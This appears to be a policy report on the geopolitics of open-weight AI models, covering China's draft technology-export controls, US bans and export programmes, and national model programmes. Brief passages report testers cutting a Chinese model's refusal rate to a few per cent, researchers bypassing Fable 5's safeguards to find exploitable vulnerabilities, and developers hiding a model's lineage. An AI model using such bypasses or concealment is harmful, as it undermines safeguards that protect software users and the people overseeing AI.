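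The government's and the companies' interests align most closely on domestic chips. Most AI software runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it hard for customers to switch. When a model's weights are public, Huawei or any other Chinese chipmaker can adapt its hardware and software to that model without the developer's help. Liang said that domestic products were quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage, though it still took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and production remained limited. Cheung and Wang regard this as one of Beijing's main reasons for backing open weights. It gives Beijing a reason to want popular models published in China whether or not foreigners use them.

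### The models that stayed closed

China's largest technology companies have kept some of their leading models closed, which suggests that the government was not directing companies to publish. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published some models but keeps its main family, Doubao, closed. Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 but kept its larger successor, ERNIE 5.0, closed. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but sold the strongest of the Qwen 3 generation, Qwen 3 Max, only through its API.

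Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026 over open releases. The technical team wanted to release everything, while managers gave more weight to API revenue. Cheung and Wang say the split may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business. The dispute suggests that Alibaba itself decides whether to release its models openly.

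On 13 August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, the first time it had done so for one of its top "Max" models. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) describes the release as part of a wave. DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro the same day, and Meta had just published one model and promised the weights of its flagship. Competition is enough to explain Alibaba's decision, but the release also came four weeks after Xi's speech, so political encouragement may have helped the technical team win the argument for it. No public evidence distinguishes between the two explanations, although ByteDance and Baidu kept their leading models closed after the same speech.

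### "Using technology to carry rules"

The clearest Chinese statement that open weights could spread Chinese rules comes from two legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei. Zhang is a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing. In June 2026 the two published an article on open weights and Chinese regulation in a Chinese university's social science journal. In Cheung and Wang's translation, they treat powerful open-weight models as a "digital public good" and argue that countries that receive them will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". They call this "using technology to carry rules" and consider it more lasting and persuasive than exporting rules alone.

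This sentence contains nearly the whole influence argument, including the step from using a model to accepting its maker's rules, which other versions leave implicit. It shows that at least some Chinese scholars think about open weights this way and are willing to say so in print, but not that the government does. Nobody has produced evidence that officials commissioned the article or acted on it, and it appeared almost a year and a half after R1, so it can't have prompted the early releases. The word "naturally" also skips over the question of whether using a technology leads to accepting its maker's norms. China itself adopted TCP/IP and Android without accepting the American norms that might have come with them.

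Articles like this one still deserve some attention because Chinese officials consult legal scholars, and ideas from law journals sometimes appear later in regulations. The claim would carry far more weight if it appeared in a State Council plan or in the criteria for a government grant. The goals stated in official texts so far are to help developing countries and narrow the gap between rich and poor in AI. These goals are compatible with Zhang and Xu's aim, but also with ordinary aid diplomacy.

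State media have come closer to the subject of rules, but in discussing export controls rather than open-weight models. In October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, defended the new controls in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). It argued that China would have a greater say in technology governance if multilateral bodies came to recognise its control standards or connect their own to them. That influence would come from other governments choosing to copy a well-designed control list, and would not depend on anyone downloading a Chinese model.

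### From talks to a draft

Until the summer of 2026, China had no licensing system aimed at open-weight releases, though legal scholars had been proposing one. At a round table that a court of the Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of control. Developers would file basic, general-purpose technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within a closely controlled group. Huang Li wanted a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang Huibin, who hoped that open models would carry Chinese rules abroad, also favoured tiered control.

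Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the talks began in June and covered both open and closed models. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

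A dispute over ownership gave officials another reason to act. Manus, which had developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. The journalist Rong Zhihui, in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), writes that the case pushed the government towards formal export rules. If so, officials worried at least as much about foreigners buying Chinese AI companies as about foreigners downloading Chinese models.

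On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of controlled technology exports. The ministries asked for public comments by 15 November. The additions have no force until the ministries adopt a final catalogue, and as far as news coverage shows, they had not published one by early December. The announcement also requires companies to register exports of the 40 technologies, and that requirement has applied since 16 October.

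### What the draft would control

The catalogue's 2025 version, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a list of technologies whose export from China is prohibited and a much longer list of those whose export is restricted, meaning that the exporter needs a licence. Chen's three tiers look much like a free category, a restricted one and a prohibited one. The catalogue already worked this way, so the similarity doesn't prove that the ministry followed Chen.

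A large model falls into the restricted part if its developer trained it on what Chinese law calls "important data". The core technology of a large model is also restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

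Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category, would go on the prohibited list, whatever their size.

Chinese models will probably reach the parameter limit before the training limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each active parameter. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time, so Moonshot would have to train it on roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. That is more than four times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Later stages of training add to the total, but the gap is large.

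A company could avoid the parameter limit by building a slightly smaller model, but the ranking condition would partly prevent this. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the limit but ranks in the top ten. Rong expects the rules not to restrict it because DeepSeek has already published its weights, but a closed model of the same size and rank would be restricted. Rankings are an awkward basis for a legal duty because neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian names the ranking that officials would use, the published ones disagree, and a model can drop out of the top ten when a foreign competitor releases a better one.

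The draft also covers agents, chip design and the technology that links large groups of chips. An agent system would be restricted if, for example, it could choose among 200 or more outside tools with at least 90 per cent accuracy. A developer might therefore need a licence to export the software around a model even where the model itself can be exported freely. The draft would put AI systems that write and mutate malicious code on the prohibited list, and systems that help find software vulnerabilities on the restricted list.

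### The easy routes abroad

The ministry's spokesperson spent much of the accompanying interview, CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), on exceptions. The spokesperson said companies would get automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, with approval essentially as soon as they report it. The same would apply to companies that run their own computing centres abroad, do joint research with foreign resources or take part in writing international standards.

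The controls would not cover technology that developers have already made public through open-source release or academic papers. They would also not cover the use of a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a foreign customer sends questions to a server in China, the technology stays in China, but installing the model on that customer's machines is an export.

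These exceptions favour open release over private sales. Suppose a Chinese developer has a new model above the thresholds and a foreign bank wants to run it on its own servers. If the developer installs a closed copy there, it needs an ordinary licence, which the ministry may refuse. If it publishes the weights, the licence is automatic and the bank can download the model. A government that mainly feared the spread of powerful models would be unlikely to write such a rule.

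The spokesperson also promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports between members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based cooperation organisation, when the exports are for training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. This is the only part of the package that links better access to membership of a Chinese-led body. It can't add much for published weights, which everyone would get on nearly automatic terms anyway. It could matter for things a country can't download, such as an unpublished model installed in a ministry or the plans and software for a large computing centre. The ministry has not said what the easier terms are, or whether members must accept anything in return.

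### Kimi K3 under the draft

Kimi K3 shows how these rules would work together. Its 2.8 trillion parameters put it above the parameter limit, and Moonshot published its weights on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. The table applies the draft to K3 and to a hypothetical unpublished successor of the same size, assuming that Moonshot trained neither on core data.

| What Moonshot does | Kimi K3, already published | An unpublished successor |
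|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Outside the controls | Restricted, with an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Probably outside the controls | Restricted, with an ordinary licence |
| Installs it in its own cloud abroad | Probably outside the controls | Restricted, and may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Offers it through an API or app | Outside the controls | Outside the controls |

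The exemption probably applies to an installation, but it covers only public technology, and an installation may involve more than that. Moonshot might deliver a version of K3 further trained for the customer, or unpublished software. Officials could then decide that only the public file was exempt.

Closed models get no such exemption. Rong gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters. Baidu could keep selling API access to it abroad, but would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's own servers.

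Beijing would have no control over the copies of K3 that people already have. It could block the successor by refusing a licence or by moving a technology from the restricted list to the prohibited one. The ministry says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops, and describes this as a way to remove outdated items, but it could add new ones by the same procedure.

### The registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax

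The registration duty took effect on 16 October and also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on that date. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can name further cases. The exporter decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then reports who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

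The form suits a sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and usually no price. Companies still seem to treat open releases as covered. A week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing.

English-language reports made this sound more like a permit. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation saying the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese sentence mentions completed procedures and releases but no grant of rights. The announcement also includes a request for information but doesn't describe any approval. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters, so the account rests on a single state-media source with an interest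 in showing that the rules were harmless.

Even so, companies now have a new duty to tell the government about listed technology before it goes abroad. As far as the announcement shows, a registration officer can't refuse, but the ministry can telephone a company once it knows what the company plans to publish. The duty has not stopped large releases. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model well above the draft's parameter limit.

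The companies also helped write the rules. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the drafters kept adjusting the AI entries over several months as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The lawyers were speaking to state media, but the published rules support their account. Reports in July had suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to China's best models, but by October the controls did not cover API access, and open release had its own fast route.

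### The degree of backing that the evidence supports

Encouragement best describes the government's role in most Chinese open-weight releases up to October 2026. This fits the plans, Xi's speech and the rewards for academics, and is consistent with ByteDance keeping Doubao closed. Officials only tolerated DeepSeek's early models, and began to celebrate the company once it was famous. The government's role in Z.ai also includes funding, since state bodies own part of the company, but Li attributes its decision to begin publishing models to DeepSeek's success and American customers.

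There is no good evidence that China's government directs companies to release open-weight models. Officials may have pressured companies in private, and Alibaba's change of course in August is the most likely case. But ERNIE 5.0, Doubao and the long argument over Qwen 3 Max would be hard to explain if the government had been ordering open releases.

In early December, licensing was still a proposal, and a registration duty applied instead. If the ministries adopt the draft as it stands, every new Chinese open-weight model above the thresholds will need a licence. "State-backed" will then be accurate in the sense that the state licensed the release, which was not true of DeepSeek's R1. The government would still not be the cause of the release, but it could more easily withhold the next version from foreign users, who already have the published one. How freely the ministry means to use that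 power will be clearer once a company asks to publish a model that officials would prefer to keep in China.

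## How the United States and other governments use and answer open releases

A government may back open models to spread its influence by getting other countries to build on its technology, simply to deny that influence to a rival, or to depend less on foreign suppliers. One release can serve all three aims, but success means something different for each. If an Indonesian company drops Alibaba's Qwen for a French model, the United States has denied China a user without gaining one. Switzerland's national model can succeed by reducing the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, even if no one abroad downloads it.

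### The American plan and the export programme

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It wanted America to have leading open models "founded on American values". At home, it argued, open models let startups avoid relying on a closed provider and let agencies keep sensitive data in-house. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from what Americans shared.

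The White House proposed modest measures: a better market for short-term computing power, more computing for academics, and meetings to encourage small businesses to use open models. It encouraged developers to publish their models but left the decision "fundamentally up to the developer". China's State Council took much the same position a month later.

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 as part of an effort to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop. Two legal scholars in China have made that argument about open weights, but no known Chinese government plan has stated it so directly.

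Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. The government promotes the packages it selects and may speed up their export licences or help them find finance, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 2026 deadline, the agency reported in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

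The rules on models suggest that excluding China matters more than spreading American models. The Commerce Department will refuse any package with an open-weight model from a developer based in China or under Chinese control. An open-weight model from most other countries can qualify if an American company adapts, deploys and supports it. In exceptional cases, a package for one country may use a model from that country's own "national champion". A package for France could therefore use a Mistral model, which would do little to spread the behaviour of American models but would still exclude Qwen.

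The packages also preserve leverage that Washington loses when weights are published, because customers need replacement chips, cloud services and support, all of which it can withhold. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, points out that the "rivals" the White House wants to keep countries from turning to really means China.

### Who caused the American releases

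OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, two weeks after the Action Plan, but the plan did not cause the release. Chief executive Sam Altman had said in January, days after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open models, and the company announced in March that it would publish one. At the launch, Altman spoke of an open AI stack created in the United States and based on democratic values, so the company was willing to use the political argument once it had decided to release the models.

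Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family of models and has a business reason to do so, since people who run open models need chips. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time.

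Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported that month, in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Like Alibaba, Amazon rents out computing power, so it gains when customers run more models of any kind.

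There is no public evidence that the government ordered, paid for or requested any of these releases. Its influence is clearer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that publishes its models' training data and code along with their weights. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the institute's open models for scientific research, about half of it public money.

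### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Their staff had spent seven months looking at three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models.

Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an agency report. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* notes that Airbnb had earlier said it relied overwhelmingly on American models. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on running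 each. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer. A third company, Anysphere, makes Cursor and Composer 2, which is based on Kimi.

The chairs reached five findings, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists in the report's contents:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- They choose them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
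- Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.
- Open release is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, with state policy and capital behind it.
- The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The first two findings have the best support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on the leading platform, and that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the most recent independent ranking the committees had seen. The third finding concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, probably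 with their government's awareness, which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed it.

The fourth finding goes beyond the public evidence. The chairs cite state investors, subsidised computing power and the State Council's support for open source. They also cite researchers at a state academy who described a combination of low-cost exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". That phrase shows some people in state institutions want foreigners to depend on Chinese models, but none of this evidence shows that officials decided what the companies published.

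The chairs compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's evidence fits this comparison poorly, because the company said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately, even though replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The chairs' point about tracing is stronger, because a renamed model inside another company's product is harder to find than a radio on a mast.

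Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models. They would also ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for federal work. The bans would not cover Airbnb's support assistant unless it was part of a federal contract. An earlier article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), quoted industry experts who called the investigation politically driven.

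### The argument over a wider ban

The Trump administration considered going further in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials discussed trade restrictions on several Chinese laboratories and an order that would have made American companies liable for breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation blocked each proposal. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of a ban.

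Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir were among the companies that wrote to policymakers on 24 July to defend access to open weights. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and favoured controls based on what a model can do. The startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies sent their own letter, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied had built products on open-weight models. These companies have money at stake. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its AI spending nearly in half while running models such as Kimi and GLM-5.2, according to its chief executive. Lobbying continued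 into December, when the Business Software Alliance asked Congress to preserve access, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

The United States had no general ban on commercial use of Chinese AI models by early December, but existing law restricts their use in defence. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act forbids the Pentagon and its contractors to use AI from China and three other countries, subject to waivers, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The ban also covers "successor AI" from DeepSeek and affiliates of its parent, High-Flyer, according to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*.

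Two proposals would extend the restrictions to products built on Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced in October, would bar all federal agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese models. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers and covers any model "substantially derived" from theirs, whether by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. CTB with Zhou Zhou expect such rules to discourage the use of Chinese models outside government too, because a company that sells even a little software to the government may prefer to drop them entirely rather than maintain two versions.

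### A hard case: Cursor's Composer 2

JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved. Composer 2 is one such model. The American company that sells it need not send any data to China, and its customers include programmers who may write software for the government.

It is hard to say whether Composer 2 is "substantially derived" from Kimi. It started from Moonshot's weights, which suggests that it is. But after the connection became public, a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Distillation makes the question harder. Inkling, for example, was trained partly on examples generated by Kimi but contains none of its weights. A White House official has also said that Moonshot distilled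 Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. A strict rule on ancestry could therefore restrict an American product because of what a Chinese developer had learned from an American model.

An inspector who has the weights of two models can compare the numbers directly to check whether one was built from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes each number only slightly, so a derivative stays close to its parent, while models trained separately have unrelated numbers even if they share a design. A developer who wants to hide the connection can reorder parts of the network without changing its answers, but some tests can still find the match.

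Cursor's customers don't have Composer 2's weights, so they have to look for indirect signs, such as unusual ways of splitting text into tokens or errors that the suspected parent also makes. These signs are weaker evidence, and a developer can hide some of them. An outside developer exposed Composer 2 through a much simpler clue, a model name in Cursor's own software that appeared to identify Kimi, which a more careful company could have removed. If a developer used another model's answers but not its weights, there may be no reliable evidence unless someone keeps and discloses the training records.

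Enforcement would work best against businesses that already deal with the government. A contractor that falsely certifies its software risks losing contracts and facing fraud claims, and an employee can report it. The Commerce Department could also use its powers over foreign technology to stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models. It used these powers against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese connected cars in 2025. Neither measure would reach a company that quietly runs a downloaded model on its own machines, because there would be no invoice from the developer and no traffic to China. A ban could remove Chinese models from most large American companies, but it would not stop a determined user.

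An American ban would also do little to reduce Chinese influence in other countries. Users in Kenya or Indonesia would still have the weights. They might have fewer American products built on Kimi, but the ban would not give them a new alternative to Kimi itself.

Labels would be easier to introduce than a ban. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners have published minimum contents for an AI "bill of materials", an ingredients list that includes where a model came from, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues such lists need more foundational work before wide use. They would also need a rule for describing the origin of a model that Moonshot trained, Cursor retrained and a European company hosts.

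Cursor's customers would have learned something from an honest origin label, and a buyer with federal contracts needs to know a model's origin whatever the tests show. The Just Security article goes too far when it argues that labels would mean nothing without public test results. But an origin label doesn't tell an ordinary buyer whether the product is safe. Another article on the site, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes making all models pass the same safety tests, whatever their country of origin. Inspectors could then test Composer 2 without having to work out which model it was built on.

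### Four national programmes

Governments elsewhere mostly want to avoid depending on either the United States or China. Washington's suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gave them another reason, though all four of these programmes began before then.

The United Arab Emirates has the most direct state involvement. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre that the Abu Dhabi government owns and funds, published Falcon 40B in 2023. The institute first asked commercial users for royalties but dropped the demand within days. Falcon briefly led a popular ranking of open models, which brought the country attention out of proportion to its size. Many developers have downloaded Falcon, but there is little evidence that foreign companies or governments rely on it. A state-backed company, AI71, sells services built on Falcon.

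The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a public university in Abu Dhabi, and are unrelated to Kimi K2. In September 2025 the university and G42, an Emirati technology group, released K2 Think as a national achievement. They served it on American chips from Cerebras but had built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so the release spread Chinese weights as well as the Emirates' reputation. For the next version, in January 2026, the university used a base model it had trained itself, which brought K2 closer to the independence its backers had advertised.

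**Switzerland** paid for the open-weight model Apertus through its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre, which released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can learn how to build a successor. They also excluded data from websites that had opted out of AI training. If others copied that practice, Switzerland would have spread a norm by example. The telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers, and researchers use it, but it is well behind the leading open-weight models and has no comparable following abroad.

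**France**'s ministers have promoted Mistral, and its armed forces have an agreement to use the company's models. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. Private investors supplied most of the money, and the state investment bank Bpifrance took a smaller stake. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became the largest shareholder in 2025. Mistral publishes many of its models but has kept others closed or restricted their commercial use. Its customers include European companies that want a supplier outside the United States and China. In the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France resisted strict rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect Mistral. The company may have influenced France's position on AI rules more than its models have influenced the positions of others.

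**Singapore** committed S$70 million in 2023 to a national programme for models that handle Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore, the public body that makes the SEA-LION models, trained its first versions from scratch and then built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version that Alibaba helped to train, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages and dialects. AI Singapore publishes the weights, and the Indonesian technology group GoTo used earlier SEA-LION models for its Indonesian-language system. Singapore has also kept a Gemma version, so using Qwen3 does not commit it to China. It wants to depend less on models that serve its region badly, and is willing to use American or Chinese weights to do so.

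| Release or programme | Main aim of the state | The state's part |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon | Spreading American influence and denying China's | Encourages |
| Allen Institute's models | Open research at home | Funds in part |
| American AI Exports Program | Denying China markets, then spreading American technology | Selects and promotes |
| Falcon and K2 | Reputation abroad and less dependence | Funds, and directs through public bodies |
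| Apertus | Less dependence | Funds through public institutions |
| Mistral | Less dependence | Encourages, buys and holds a small stake |
| SEA-LION | Less dependence, with some regional influence | Funds and directs |

### Competing releases and dangerous capabilities

If most countries will use whatever works, the obvious American response to Qwen and Kimi is a better free model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that closed models cannot fill this role, because many users want to modify a model and keep their data on their own machines. If the United States gave up on open weights, those users would turn to Chinese models, some of which have weak safeguards. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety standards. He also hopes that American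 researchers can develop safeguards that are hard to remove and share them with everyone, including China.

Critics object that such a race would give more people access to dangerous capabilities, and the House chairs' own report contains some evidence for this. According to the report, Z.ai's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools without human help, and testers cut its refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. The chairs also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. American weights would also be impossible to recall once released, and nobody has yet shown that safeguards in a highly capable open model can survive a determined effort to remove them.

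Whether an American release adds to the danger depends on what attackers can already download. Ergo probably adds little, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public and scored higher on two coding tests. But a government that pays for the best open model is funding one stronger than Kimi, which would give Chinese companies a reason to release something stronger still. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Defenders use those months to find and repair weaknesses, and a subsidised race could leave them less time.

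The government could reduce this risk by funding models for their low prices, reliability and coverage of neglected languages, and by refusing to fund any model more useful to attackers than those already public. Developers can also filter dangerous biology out of the training data, which leaves less for anyone to recover. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, one of the main things customers want. The United States could compete fairly safely for work like Airbnb's customer support, but competing with Kimi for programmers' business would be riskier.

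## Whether downloading a model makes a country dependent on its maker's state

The White House's plan and the House chairs' report both assume that when a country runs services on a foreign state's models, that state gains leverage over it. How much leverage the state gains depends mostly on where the model runs and who else could supply one.

### Cutting off and watching

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments use economic networks as weapons. Many networks grow around a few hubs that nearly everyone has to use. A government with power over a hub can bar others from it (the "chokepoint effect"). It can also collect the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone).

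Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange payments across borders. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank could hardly leave because the other banks all used it. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT records after September 2001 to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions. The banks that founded SWIFT had themselves wanted to avoid depending on a rival system from First National City Bank of New York.

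To use a hub in this way, a government needs legal or physical control over it, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could watch internet traffic through American companies but had no legal mechanism for shutting other countries out. They don't expect these effects in markets where many suppliers sell a commodity and buyers need no shared infrastructure.

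A model that runs on the user's own machines gives the maker's government neither kind of leverage, because no questions or answers pass through the maker. The closest thing to a hub is the site where people download the model. For most Chinese models outside China, that is Hugging Face, an American company, so the US government has more power over this hub than the Chinese government does. Publishers on Hugging Face's top paid plan can get a log of individual download requests, with users' identities removed. They can use it to gauge interest in a model, but not to see what anyone later asks it.

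A customer may instead run published weights on the maker's cloud, for example Qwen on machines rented from Alibaba. For as long as the customer stays, Alibaba can in principle read what the customer processes on those machines. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so the state has a legal basis for seeking that data. Alibaba could also end the contract, but the customer could then run the same model on another company's machines, so the disruption would last only until the move was complete.

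Both effects apply in full when a customer uses a closed model hosted by its maker. The maker receives every request, and the customer has no copy of the model to take elsewhere. A maker that hosts an open-weight model can see just as much, but it has a weaker chokepoint because other companies can serve the same weights.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example of a chokepoint in AI so far is American, and it involved a closed model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence, through the Project Glasswing programme.

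Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on.

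Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers' prompts led the model to find several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then tried the same tasks on weaker models, and many of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The order therefore kept foreigners from using an American model because of an ability they could also get from a Chinese one.

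The order may have had little to do with foreign policy. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, could not tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about national security. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that the concern went beyond one company.

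Whatever its motive, the United States had the legal means to shut foreigners out of a hosted AI model with a single letter, though it may have lacked a way to shut them out of the internet. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the letter the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

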